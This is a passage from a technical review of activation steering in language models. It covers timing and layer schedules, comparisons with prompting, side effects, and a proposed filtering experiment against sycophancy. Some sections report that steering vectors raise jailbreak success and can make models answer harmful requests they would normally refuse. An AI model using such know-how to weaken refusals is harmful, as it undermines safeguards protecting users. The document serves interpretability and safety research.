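A schedule can also respond to the activations. In a follow-up, *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), the researchers compared random steering with two rules that read zₜ, the activation's coordinate along the desired direction. The first, CFP, steers a token if zₜ is below a threshold. The second, CLABS, rescales zₜ to a standard score sₜ and calculates its shortfall from a target s*:

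eₜ = s* − sₜ.

It then smooths the shortfalls with an exponential average, the causal low-pass filter described earlier, to get ēₜ. It steers the token with probability p₀ + κₚeₜ + κᵢēₜ, clipped to between 0 and 1, so steering is more likely after a long shortfall than after a brief one.

When only a small share of tokens could be steered, both rules shifted behavior two to three times as much as random selection. With about half of the tokens steered, CLABS produced 89 to 92 percent of the full effect on fear and sadness. To measure side effects, the researchers applied the toxicity vector while Gemma 2 2B answered ordinary instructions. The last column shows how often GPT-5 mini preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one.

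| Steering | Perplexity | Steered reply preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – |
| Random, 50% of tokens | 30.2 | 50.1% |
| CFP, 50% of tokens | 24.5 | 57.1% |
| CLABS, 50% of tokens | 23.9 | 56.2% |
| Every token | 41.2 | 43.2% |

Pushing at low points may give better text because it reduces the variance of zₜ, while pushing at random increases it. If zₜ alternates between 1 and −1, its variance is 1. Adding 1 at a random half of the tokens raises the variance to 1.25, but adding 1 only at the low points gives 1, 0, 1, 0, with a variance of 0.25. CFP pushes at low points without any memory and scores about the same in the table as the rule with the low-pass filter, so the filter contributes little to text quality here.

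In theory, the feedback also acts much like a high-pass filter, suppressing slow drift away from the target and slightly amplifying fast variation. Eshraghi and colleagues analyze CLABS with a linear model in which a fraction φ of the alignment score carries over from one token to the next. With φ = 0.9, a steady disturbance of 1 per token eventually shifts the score by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Feedback that cancels a further 0.3 of the score at each step reduces this shift to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. If the disturbance instead alternates in sign at every token, the score oscillates with an amplitude of 1/1.9 = 0.53 without feedback and 1/1.6 = 0.63 with it. The filtering effect is derived from the linear model, not from a measured spectrum.

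### One push at the start

In the same linear model with φ = 0.9, less than 1 percent of a single push remains after 44 tokens. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found effects that last much longer. Their method, Prefix Steering, applies an ordinary steering vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four.

They tested it on Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and on OLMo 3 7B and 32B. The five tasks were to refuse harmful requests, write with positive sentiment, write politely, give the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and give that answer in plain text. They measured general ability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, or on the mathematics problems.

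Steering only the first one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token and reduced accuracy less. In OLMo 3 7B, steering a short prefix produced most of the refusals that full steering did, and steering for longer added few refusals but lowered accuracy further. In some settings, full steering had a stronger effect than steering a short prefix, as did schedules that gradually reduced the strength or adjusted it to the model's state. None of these methods consistently beat short-prefix steering on both behavior and accuracy.

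Two features of the experimental design may favor Prefix Steering. Zhu and Zhu computed every steering vector from activations at the final prompt token, which is where Prefix Steering applies it, whereas full steering also adds it at hundreds of other positions. For additive steering, they tried only four strengths, each ten times the last, so full steering might work best at an intermediate strength they didn't test. All five tasks involve adding a desired behavior, so the results don't show whether Prefix Steering can remove an unwanted one, unless refusing harmful requests counts as removing harmful help.

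### How an early push lasts

One way an early push can influence later tokens is through attention. The steered token's cached keys and values reflect the push for the rest of the reply, although each later token may give them only a small share of its attention.

Zhu and Zhu show how a single strong push can stand in for many weak ones. Suppose an attention head gives weight aᵢ to token i, and steering with strength λ applies to a set of tokens. If the attention weights stay fixed, steering only token j has the same effect on the head's output when its strength is

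λ · Σaᵢ / aⱼ, with the sum running over the steered tokens.

For example, if five tokens have a combined attention weight of 0.10 and the first has 0.04, a strength of 0.1 at all five is equivalent to 0.25 at the first alone. The effect on the head therefore depends on the attention-weighted sum of the strengths. If the head attends equally to all tokens, this sum is proportional to the zero-frequency component of the schedule. If it attends mainly to the end of the prompt, the strength at the first steered token matters most. In a test on OLMo 3 7B with 128 steered tokens, the predicted strength matched the attention output better than the other strengths tried.

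Steering one token can also affect later tokens through the generated text. In one example, steering the last prompt token led the model to begin its reply with "Sorry". An ordinary refusal followed, and that first word might have been enough to produce it without the altered activation in the cache. The formatting tasks are harder to explain this way because the required format appears only after a long solution. But the steering vector for these tasks is the difference between activations with and without a formatting instruction, so steering may leave something like that instruction in the cache.

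Zhu and Zhu leave open which route matters more. One could test this by copying the first part of a steered reply into an unsteered model, which would compute a fresh cache from the text alone. If the behavior continued at the same rate, the text would be enough to sustain it.

The effect of steering for longer also depends on the behavior. In the block experiment on Gemma, doubling the steered window from 32 to 64 tokens barely changed the reduction in toxicity (0.230 to 0.232) but nearly doubled the increase in fear (0.070 to 0.135). Apparently, early steering was enough to keep toxicity low, but increasing fear required continued steering. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) also suggests that the first few generated tokens matter, since it predicts from their hidden states whether steering will succeed.

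### Layers as time steps

Steering strength can also vary across layers. Because layers only add to the residual stream, a steering vector added at one layer persists through later layers unless they counteract it, but no direct connection carries it to the next token.

Zhao (2026), in *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, added a vector for concise writing at layer 12 of Qwen3.5 0.8B and measured how the activations changed. The cosine similarity between this change and the vector was 0.62 at layer 12, 0.42 at layer 17 and 0.18 at layer 23. Spreading the same total strength over several layers shortened replies by a further 19 characters on average. This is limited evidence, since vectors for other personas worked almost as well as the one for concise writing.

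Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat layers as time steps and borrow a standard controller from engineering. Let r(k) be the difference at layer k between mean activations on desired and undesired examples. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of r(k). PID Steering, named after the controller's proportional, integral and derivative terms, adds

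u(k) = Kₚ r(k) + Kᵢ Σ r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k − 1)), with the sum running over all earlier layers j.

The proportional term corrects the current difference but can leave a constant error, just as a car's cruise control may settle slightly below the set speed on a hill. The integral term grows while the error persists, which pushes the error toward zero. It can also overshoot, which the derivative term limits by opposing rapid changes. Across layers, the integral term emphasizes low-frequency variation and the derivative term emphasizes high-frequency variation.

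If the differences at the first three layers are 4, 3 and 2, and the constants are Kₚ = 1, Kᵢ = 0.1 and K_d = 0.05, the strength at the third layer is

2 + 0.1 × (4 + 3) + 0.05 × (2 − 3) = 2.65.

The controller runs only while researchers compute the vectors from example texts. They steer the earlier layers, measure the difference that remains at the next layer, and use that difference to calculate the layer's vector. The vectors are fixed during generation, so the method doesn't adjust to a reply as it develops.

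Nguyen and colleagues tested toxicity on 1,000 prompts and averaged the results over ten runs. Mean-AcT also computes its vectors layer by layer, but it has only the proportional term. Contrastive Activation Addition is ordinary difference-in-means steering.

| Model and method | Toxic, by classifier | Toxic, by LLM judge | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unsteered | 4.17% | 13.42% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
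| Contrastive Activation Addition | 1.20% | 5.35% | 14.60 | 51.7% |
| Mean-AcT, layer by layer | 0.68% | 3.23% | 14.92 | 51.8% |
| PID Steering | 0.51% | 2.90% | 15.22 | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, unsteered | 5.80% | 15.00% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 1.82% | 6.70% | 9.40 | 64.3% |
| Mean-AcT, layer by layer | 1.21% | 5.09% | 9.83 | 64.2% |
| PID Steering | 0.72% | 4.36% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

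PID Steering had the lowest toxicity in both models. The toxicity rate fell by a factor of about eight when measured by the classifier, but only by factors of 4.6 and 3.4 when measured by the judge. Mean-AcT achieved most of the same improvement in Gemma, and PID Steering's further drop from 0.68 to 0.51 percent is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.21. A second experiment measured how often steering made models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse. PID Steering succeeded 1.6 to 5.8 percentage points more often than difference-in-means steering in five models.

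The integral term also makes steering stronger. If r(k) stayed at 2 for 20 layers, Kᵢ = 0.1 would add 4 to the proportional term's 2 at the next layer. Toxicity in Gemma fell sharply as Kᵢ rose from 0 to 0.05, but a proportional controller with the same total strength might have achieved some of that reduction.

### Models that recover while steering continues

The effect of steering can change during generation even when its strength is constant. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while adding an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while adding a feature for body positions, it began by discussing standing and sitting. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant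 explanation, although the steering had not changed.

When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 percent of 4,877 replies, while the four smaller models did so in less than 1 percent. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart. The measure counts only explicit restarts, so it may undercount how often models return to the subject.

To find out what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of off-topic replies into the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent under steering. About 95 percent of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. The off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and continued steering makes recovery harder.

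They also tested whether relevant text keeps a steered reply on topic. On a 100-point scale, steered text scored 8.7 with no relevant text before it and 30.4 after a relevant passage written without steering. The text that followed actual restarts scored 54.5. Relevant context thus explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest may partly reflect selection, because a reply counts as a recovery only if its second attempt is better than its first.

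The spectrum of a steering schedule need not match the spectrum of its effect. When a model recovers from constant steering, the added signal contains only zero frequency, but the reply changes abruptly from off-topic to relevant. A constant input can't cause such a late switch in a linear system with a fixed response. Similar recovery could weaken a vector meant to suppress sycophancy, but McKenzie and colleagues didn't test steering aimed at safety.

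### The missing filtering experiment

No published study appears to have removed a band of token-position frequencies from a language model's residual stream during generation and then measured the change in an unwanted behavior. CLABS comes closest in a text model. It reduces toxicity by applying a causal low-pass filter to a signal from the residual stream, but it uses the filtered signal only to decide when to add a fixed vector. Subtracting the running average along v instead would test filtering directly.

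Lu and colleagues reduced hallucination by reshaping attention frequencies over the image grid. They also applied a low-pass filter to hidden states, to study which frequencies the model needs rather than to reduce hallucination. Performance stayed stable under mild filtering but collapsed under strong filtering.

*TARS* (2025) uses a Fourier transform of hidden states along tokens in a training loss to reduce hallucination in multimodal models, so the trained model runs without a filter. The transform gave better results than a squared-difference loss, which the paper attributes to the transform spreading local changes over all frequencies. That can't be the whole explanation, because the transform preserves the total squared difference, apart from scale. The benefit would have to come from weighting frequencies differently or from ignoring their phases.

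*FourierSampler* (2026) applies a moving band-pass filter to activations along the text in diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens in any order. The filtered activations determine which positions the model fills in first, starting with those dominated by low frequencies. The method aims to improve generation in general rather than suppress a particular behavior. Despite its title, *Suppressing VLM Hallucinations with Spectral Representation Filtering* (2025) filters directions ranked by variance, not frequencies across token positions.

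## How linear steering performs, and what a fair comparison needs

A fair test of a filter that suppresses sycophancy would compare it with a fixed steering vector and with a simpler method, an instruction in the prompt. In recent benchmarks covering hundreds of targets, instructions usually work better than steering vectors.

### Vectors against plain prompts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests how well steering methods make Gemma 2 2B and 9B include a given concept in their answers to ordinary instructions, using 500 concepts. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other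 half. They also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

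How well a method detected a concept was a poor guide to how well it steered. The probe's direction detected concepts almost as well as any other method but steered worse than an SAE feature. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but lowered the steering score from 0.165 to 0.157.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that these results understate how well SAEs can steer. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that Stack Exchange users give their posts, and kept the 50 best matches among features with a clear influence on the output. These features steered nearly as well as LoRA, though still not as well as prompting. However, this procedure selects concepts that have a good feature, and a developer who wants less sycophancy can't switch to another concept if sycophancy lacks one.

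The specificity of the target matters a great deal. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, defined targets at three levels. A broad target might be enthusiasm, a middle one celebratory emphasis, and a fine one the word "hooray". The table averages their scores for Gemma 2 9B over language style, personality and sentiment, on a scale from 0 to 4. (Their text gives slightly lower averages for the vectors than their table of results implies.)

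| Method | Broad | Middle | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS (trained vector) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Difference-in-means steering matches prompting on broad targets but has almost no effect when the target is a specific word. Timing may partly explain this, since "hooray" belongs at one or two tokens and steering applies the vector at every token. But RePS also uses a single vector and does much better, so timing can't be the only cause. Sycophancy is a broad target, so a plain vector should be a strong competitor there.

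*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for requirements such as writing in lowercase or ending with a fixed sentence. Across three models, prompting succeeded in 90 to 96 percent of answers and the best internal steering method in 28 to 39 percent. No internal method ever produced the fixed ending. Internal methods did slightly better than prompting on multi-step tool use, but success rates were low everywhere (10.5 against 9.5 percent in Qwen3 8B). Shortening a model's reasoning reduced its accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, one vector cut reasoning length by 23 percent and lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 51 to 34 percent, while a prompt cut length by 30 percent and left accuracy at 47 percent.

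These comparisons somewhat favor prompting, because developers train chat models to follow instructions and most of the target behaviors can be requested in a prompt. They also mostly measure how well a method adds a behavior. Suppressing sycophancy means removing one, and a model told to avoid sycophancy may not classify its own agreement as sycophantic.

### What prompts do to activations

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, investigated why prompts work better than steering vectors. They ran a model on the same reply with and without a steering prompt in front of it and subtracted the activations. For a prompt that asks for sycophancy, the difference in Llama 3.2 3B was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, a pattern that a vector of constant strength can't reproduce.

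Their replacement keeps a fixed direction v but calculates the strength at each token from the activation there:

αₜ = α · max(0, w·hₜ + b).

Training adjusts v, w and b until the edited activations resemble those the prompt produces, or until the model assigns high probability to the prompted reply. A-PSR, the version that does this at every layer, beats prompting on AxBench.

A push that varies across tokens contains nonzero frequencies, so this is some evidence that prompted sycophancy has a time-varying component. But Heyman and Vandeputte measured only the size of the push at each token and didn't compute its spectrum. If the large values fall on isolated tokens, no narrow frequency band will capture them.

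### The damage to other abilities

AxBench checks side effects only through relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. It compares 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. No activation method had a stronger effect than the main prompting baseline without causing more damage on average. The table shows part of this trade-off for the 2B model, on the same 0–2 scales. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

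| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

Steering with the difference in means harms relevance more than twice as much in a new language, while its effect on the concept stays the same (0.31). A test on prompts that resemble the training examples would not show this.

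Some weak vectors slightly improved other abilities. When Yang and colleagues reversed these vectors, the improvement disappeared or turned into a loss, so it came from the vectors' specific directions rather than from just any small disturbance.

Steering can change a model's safety even when its general ability stays about the same. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) studied steering applied during fine-tuning to keep a model from acquiring a trait. MMLU scores barely changed, but steering against hallucination lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 percentage points, far more than it reduced hallucination. Steering against sycophancy caused small shifts in either direction, depending on the model and the benchmark.

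Steering can also make a model less safe. In Qwen2.5 7B, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that vectors for harmless behaviors raised the success rate of every type of jailbreak tested. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) traces such effects to overlap with the model's refusal behavior, and also reports more refusals of harmless requests. Removing the refusal direction from the vector helped but didn't fully restore safety.

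### Why some behaviors resist a vector

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many inputs. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that, for some behaviors, a vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs, and none was clearly the best.

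In a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) examined 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B and found two properties of the training activations that predict steering success. One is how closely the activation differences within contrasting pairs, which are averaged to form the steering vector, agree in direction. If the differences for two pairs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it. If they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is the same but the similarity is only 0.32, so the vector leaves out most of the difference within each pair.

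The other is how well positive and negative examples separate along the vector. Braun measures this by

d′ = |difference between the two means| / √(average of the two variances).

If two groups have means of 1 and −1 and each has a variance of 4, d′ is 1, and a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies about 31 percent of examples.

A filter could help with poor separation if the overlap comes from content that changes at a different speed from the behavior. Suppose three quarters of that variance of 4 lies outside the behavior's frequency band. A filter that keeps only the band would reduce the variance to 1 and raise d′ to 2, which lowers the error to 16 percent. Researchers could check this on stored activations before steering the model. If no causal filter raises d′ on new text, there is little reason to expect filtering to help along that direction. A higher d′ would justify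 trying an intervention, but researchers would still have to test it, because detection predicted steering badly in AxBench.

Filtering can't fix poor agreement between the activation differences. If sycophancy lies along different directions in different conversations, a filter along the average direction misses most of it, whichever frequency band it uses.

### How a vector takes effect

A steering vector could change the attention weights, through queries and keys, or what the heads copy, through the value and output matrices. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, separated these two effects for vectors that induce or suppress refusal. At each step of a reply, they ran the model without the vector on the text so far and stored the attention weights. They then ran it with the vector but forced it to use the stored weights.

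Freezing the attention weights at those from an unsteered run reduced steering's effect by only 8.83 percent, averaged over three models and over both harmful and harmless requests. Freezing the value vectors in the same way reduced it by 64 percent. Steering still affected the frozen weights indirectly, because the unsteered run processed text that the model had generated under steering. But the steering vector's direct effect goes mostly through the value vectors and the MLPs.

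This matters for the spectrum of an edit. If the attention matrix A stays fixed, adding αv at every token changes a head's output by

A(α1vᵀ)W = α1vᵀW,

where 1 is a column of ones and W combines the head's value and output matrices. Because the rows of A sum to 1, a constant push leaves the head as a constant push, although normalization and the MLPs can still spread it to other frequencies. An edit that varies over tokens has no such protection, because A mixes neighboring values even when its weights don't change. Frozen weights might therefore matter more for a filter than for a vector, and refusal, the only behavior that Cheng and colleagues tested, may not be typical either.

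They also found that about a tenth of the connections between a model's components carry 85 percent of the effect. Setting 85 to 96 percent of a refusal vector's coordinates to zero left most of its effect in place.

### Angle and length

The same vector is a large edit at some tokens and a small one at others. For example, if v = (1, 0), adding 5v to the activations (0, 5) and (0, 20) gives (5, 5) and (5, 20). The first activation turns by 45 degrees and becomes 41 percent longer, while the second turns by 14 degrees and becomes 3 percent longer.

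Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested which of these changes matters. In seven models, probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity did as well on activations scaled to length 1 as on the originals, and probes that received only the length did little better than chance. So these concepts lie in the angle. To vary the length separately, they replaced each activation h with

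β‖h‖ · (γv + √(1 − γ²) · u),

where u is the direction of the part of h perpendicular to v. The parameter γ sets the cosine similarity with v, and β changes only the length.

With γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the intended effect by at most 2.5 points, so keeping the original length isn't always the safest choice. Ordinary addition also lengthens activations: an activation perpendicular to v becomes 40 percent longer if addition alone brings it to a cosine similarity of 0.7 with v.

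Filtering usually shortens activations. Setting the first coordinate of (3, 4) to zero reduces the vector's length from 5 to 4, and removing a frequency band similarly reduces the signal's total power. If a model writes worse after filtering, the cause could be the shorter activations rather than the missing band. Rescaling the filtered activations to their original length would show which is responsible.

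### Filtering and steering by criterion

| Criterion | Linear steering | Filter over token positions |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | About 150 contrasting pairs for most of Braun's 36 behaviors | No data for behaviors; choosing a band takes whole replies |
| Computing cost | One vector addition per token | One running average per direction, or one per coordinate |
| Use during generation | Routine | Possible with causal filters, which act with a delay |
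| Selectivity | Measured, with losses in relevance, fluency and safety | Can separate signals by speed in theory; no data for behaviors |
| Interpretability | A direction is testable, but often mixes several traits | A band has a timescale and no meaning of its own |
| Strength of evidence | Hundreds of concepts, several models, repeated failures | No data on suppressing a behavior in a text model |

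Power estimates from whole replies are also noisy. For a noise-like signal, the power estimated at one frequency from a single reply has a standard deviation as large as the power itself. Averaging over 150 replies reduces this to about 8 percent of the power, if the replies are long enough to contain the band.

The methods differ little in computation compared with what running the model takes. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a vector takes 4,096 additions per token, while reading off the coordinate along v, updating its average and subtracting the result takes about 16,000 operations. Running the model takes around 16 billion operations per token.

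Results from related methods can't fill the gaps in the right-hand column because they don't isolate the effect of a frequency band. SVD-based editing treats all frequencies alike, and slow SAE features have their own directions, so their effects can't be attributed to frequency alone.

### Four arms and two reference points

Suppose a user insists on a wrong answer to a subtraction problem. Let v be a sycophancy direction and B a causal filter that extracts the suspected band, such as an exponential average for slow variation. The main comparison is between four conditions.

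| Condition | Edited activations |
|---|---|
| No intervention | H |
| Direction only | H − gHvvᵀ |
| Filter only | H − gBH |
| Filter along the direction | H − gBHvvᵀ |

A fair comparison should test a filter against both an instruction not to defer to the user and a constant steering vector, since these are the methods it would have to replace. With arithmetic questions, a program can score the answers, so the comparison doesn't rely on a language model to judge sycophancy.

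The factor g sets the size of the edit, measured as the root-mean-square length of the change over tokens. If the band holds a quarter of the power along v, removing it is an edit half as large as removing the whole direction. Doubling g in the filtered condition would match the sizes, but it would flip the band's sign instead of removing the band. It is better to lower g to 0.5 in the direction-only condition, so that the comparison is between deleting one band and halving the whole component along v.

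The filter-only condition is harder to match in size. If v holds 1 percent of the power in the band, filtering all directions is an edit ten times as large as filtering along v, so the matched version would remove only a tenth of each coordinate's band. A failure at that strength would be weak evidence against filtering. The researchers should therefore run every condition at several strengths, including full removal, and plot the behavior against the damage at each one. They should also record changes in angle and length, because edits of equal size can rotate the activations by different amounts.

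To study when to steer, Eshraghi and colleagues varied only the timing rule and kept the direction, the layer, the strength at each steered token and all later corrections the same. A test of frequency likewise needs to vary only the frequency.

Comparing only the outputs that meet a minimum standard of text quality can unfairly favor some steering methods. When Xenos and colleagues tried this on AxBench, a mild threshold changed little, but a strict one removed different concepts for different methods. One method's average rose from 96 to 119 percent above the unsteered model only because the threshold had excluded concepts the method handled badly.

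### Controls

Comparing the chosen band with random bands that have equal power along v tests whether the choice of frequencies matters. With 20 random bands, a chosen band that is no better than the others will still come first about one time in 21.

Comparing v with random directions tests whether the choice of v matters. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) provides a good example of this control. It draws random directions with matched statistics, makes them perpendicular to the learned direction, and scales the edit to the size of each token's activation. Yang and colleagues use another useful control, a vector computed after shuffling the labels of the training examples.

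In a third control, for timing, the researchers record the correction BHvvᵀ from one reply and subtract it from another. This adds a signal with the same direction, size and spectrum, but doesn't remove anything already in the second reply. If it reduces sycophancy as much as the original filter does, the filter works by disturbing the activations rather than by removing a component.

The direction, band and layer should come from one set of conversations, the strength from a second, and the reported result from a third. Otherwise, a setting can seem to reduce sycophancy by chance. For example, six bands, five strengths and four layers make 120 settings. If none has any effect, the true rate of sycophancy is 40 percent, and each setting is tested on its own 200 prompts, the lowest measured rate will be about 31 percent on average. The third set should also include a new subject and a new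 language, because steering vectors often do more damage there.

### How many prompts

Suppose the model gives in on 40 percent of 200 prompts without an intervention and on 30 percent of 200 others with the filter. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.4 × 0.6/200 + 0.3 × 0.7/200) = 0.047.

The fall of 10 points is about 2.1 standard errors, just enough to be significant at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 19 points. An experiment of this size would miss a true 10-point effect almost half the time. Detecting an effect of that size with 80 percent probability requires about 350 prompts per condition.

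The question of interest is harder to answer because it compares two interventions. If steering along v brings the rate to 30 percent and the filter along v brings it to 25 percent, the difference is only 1.1 standard errors with 200 prompts per condition. Detecting that difference with 80 percent probability takes about 1,250 prompts per condition.

Giving every condition the same prompts makes the test more sensitive. Only the prompts on which the outcome changes then count. Suppose the filter stops the model from giving in on 30 of 200 prompts and makes it give in on 10 others. The rate again falls from 40 to 30 percent, but the test statistic is now

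(30 − 10)/√(30 + 10) = 3.2.

If the filter instead fixes 60 prompts and spoils 40, the rate falls by the same 10 points, but the statistic is only 2.0. The number of spoiled prompts is worth reporting either way, because it shows the kind of unreliability that Tan and colleagues found in steering vectors.

Capability tests need even more questions, because they are meant to rule out a loss. If accuracy is 90 percent before and after the edit, using 200 separate questions per condition leaves an uncertainty of about 6 points either way, so a 5-point loss could easily go unnoticed. With 2,000 questions per condition, the uncertainty is about 2 points. Besides the earlier checks on plain subtraction and on agreement with users who are right, these tests should cover general knowledge, harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound harmful.

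### What each outcome would mean

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| At equal size, the filter along v beats the direction alone and the random bands, with no more damage | The behavior is separable by frequency along v |
| The filter along v, the direction alone and the random bands do equally well | Only the amount removed along v matters |
| The filter works on all directions but not along v | The band matters, but v misses most of the behavior |
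| The direction alone works and no band does | The behavior is spread over frequencies, as a spike would be |
| Random directions or borrowed corrections work equally well | The edit disturbs the model in general |

A constant vector could reduce sycophancy more than the filter even if the result in the first row appears, because a vector can push the model toward disagreement while a filter can only remove agreement. The filter would then help explain how the model represents sycophancy but be of little use for controlling it. However, a filter that reduces sycophancy less than a vector might still be preferable if it preserves agreement with users who are right, because a constant push against agreement could reduce that agreement too.

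A causal filter's delay makes a negative result harder to interpret, because a slow filter may fail even when sycophancy occupies the slow band. Two further runs would help show whether the delay caused the failure. One carries the filter's average over from the user's turn, so that the filter has a history when the reply begins. The other supplies the first sentence of a neutral reply and measures whether the reply becomes sycophantic later. If the filter works only in these runs, it targeted the right band but corrected the activations too late.
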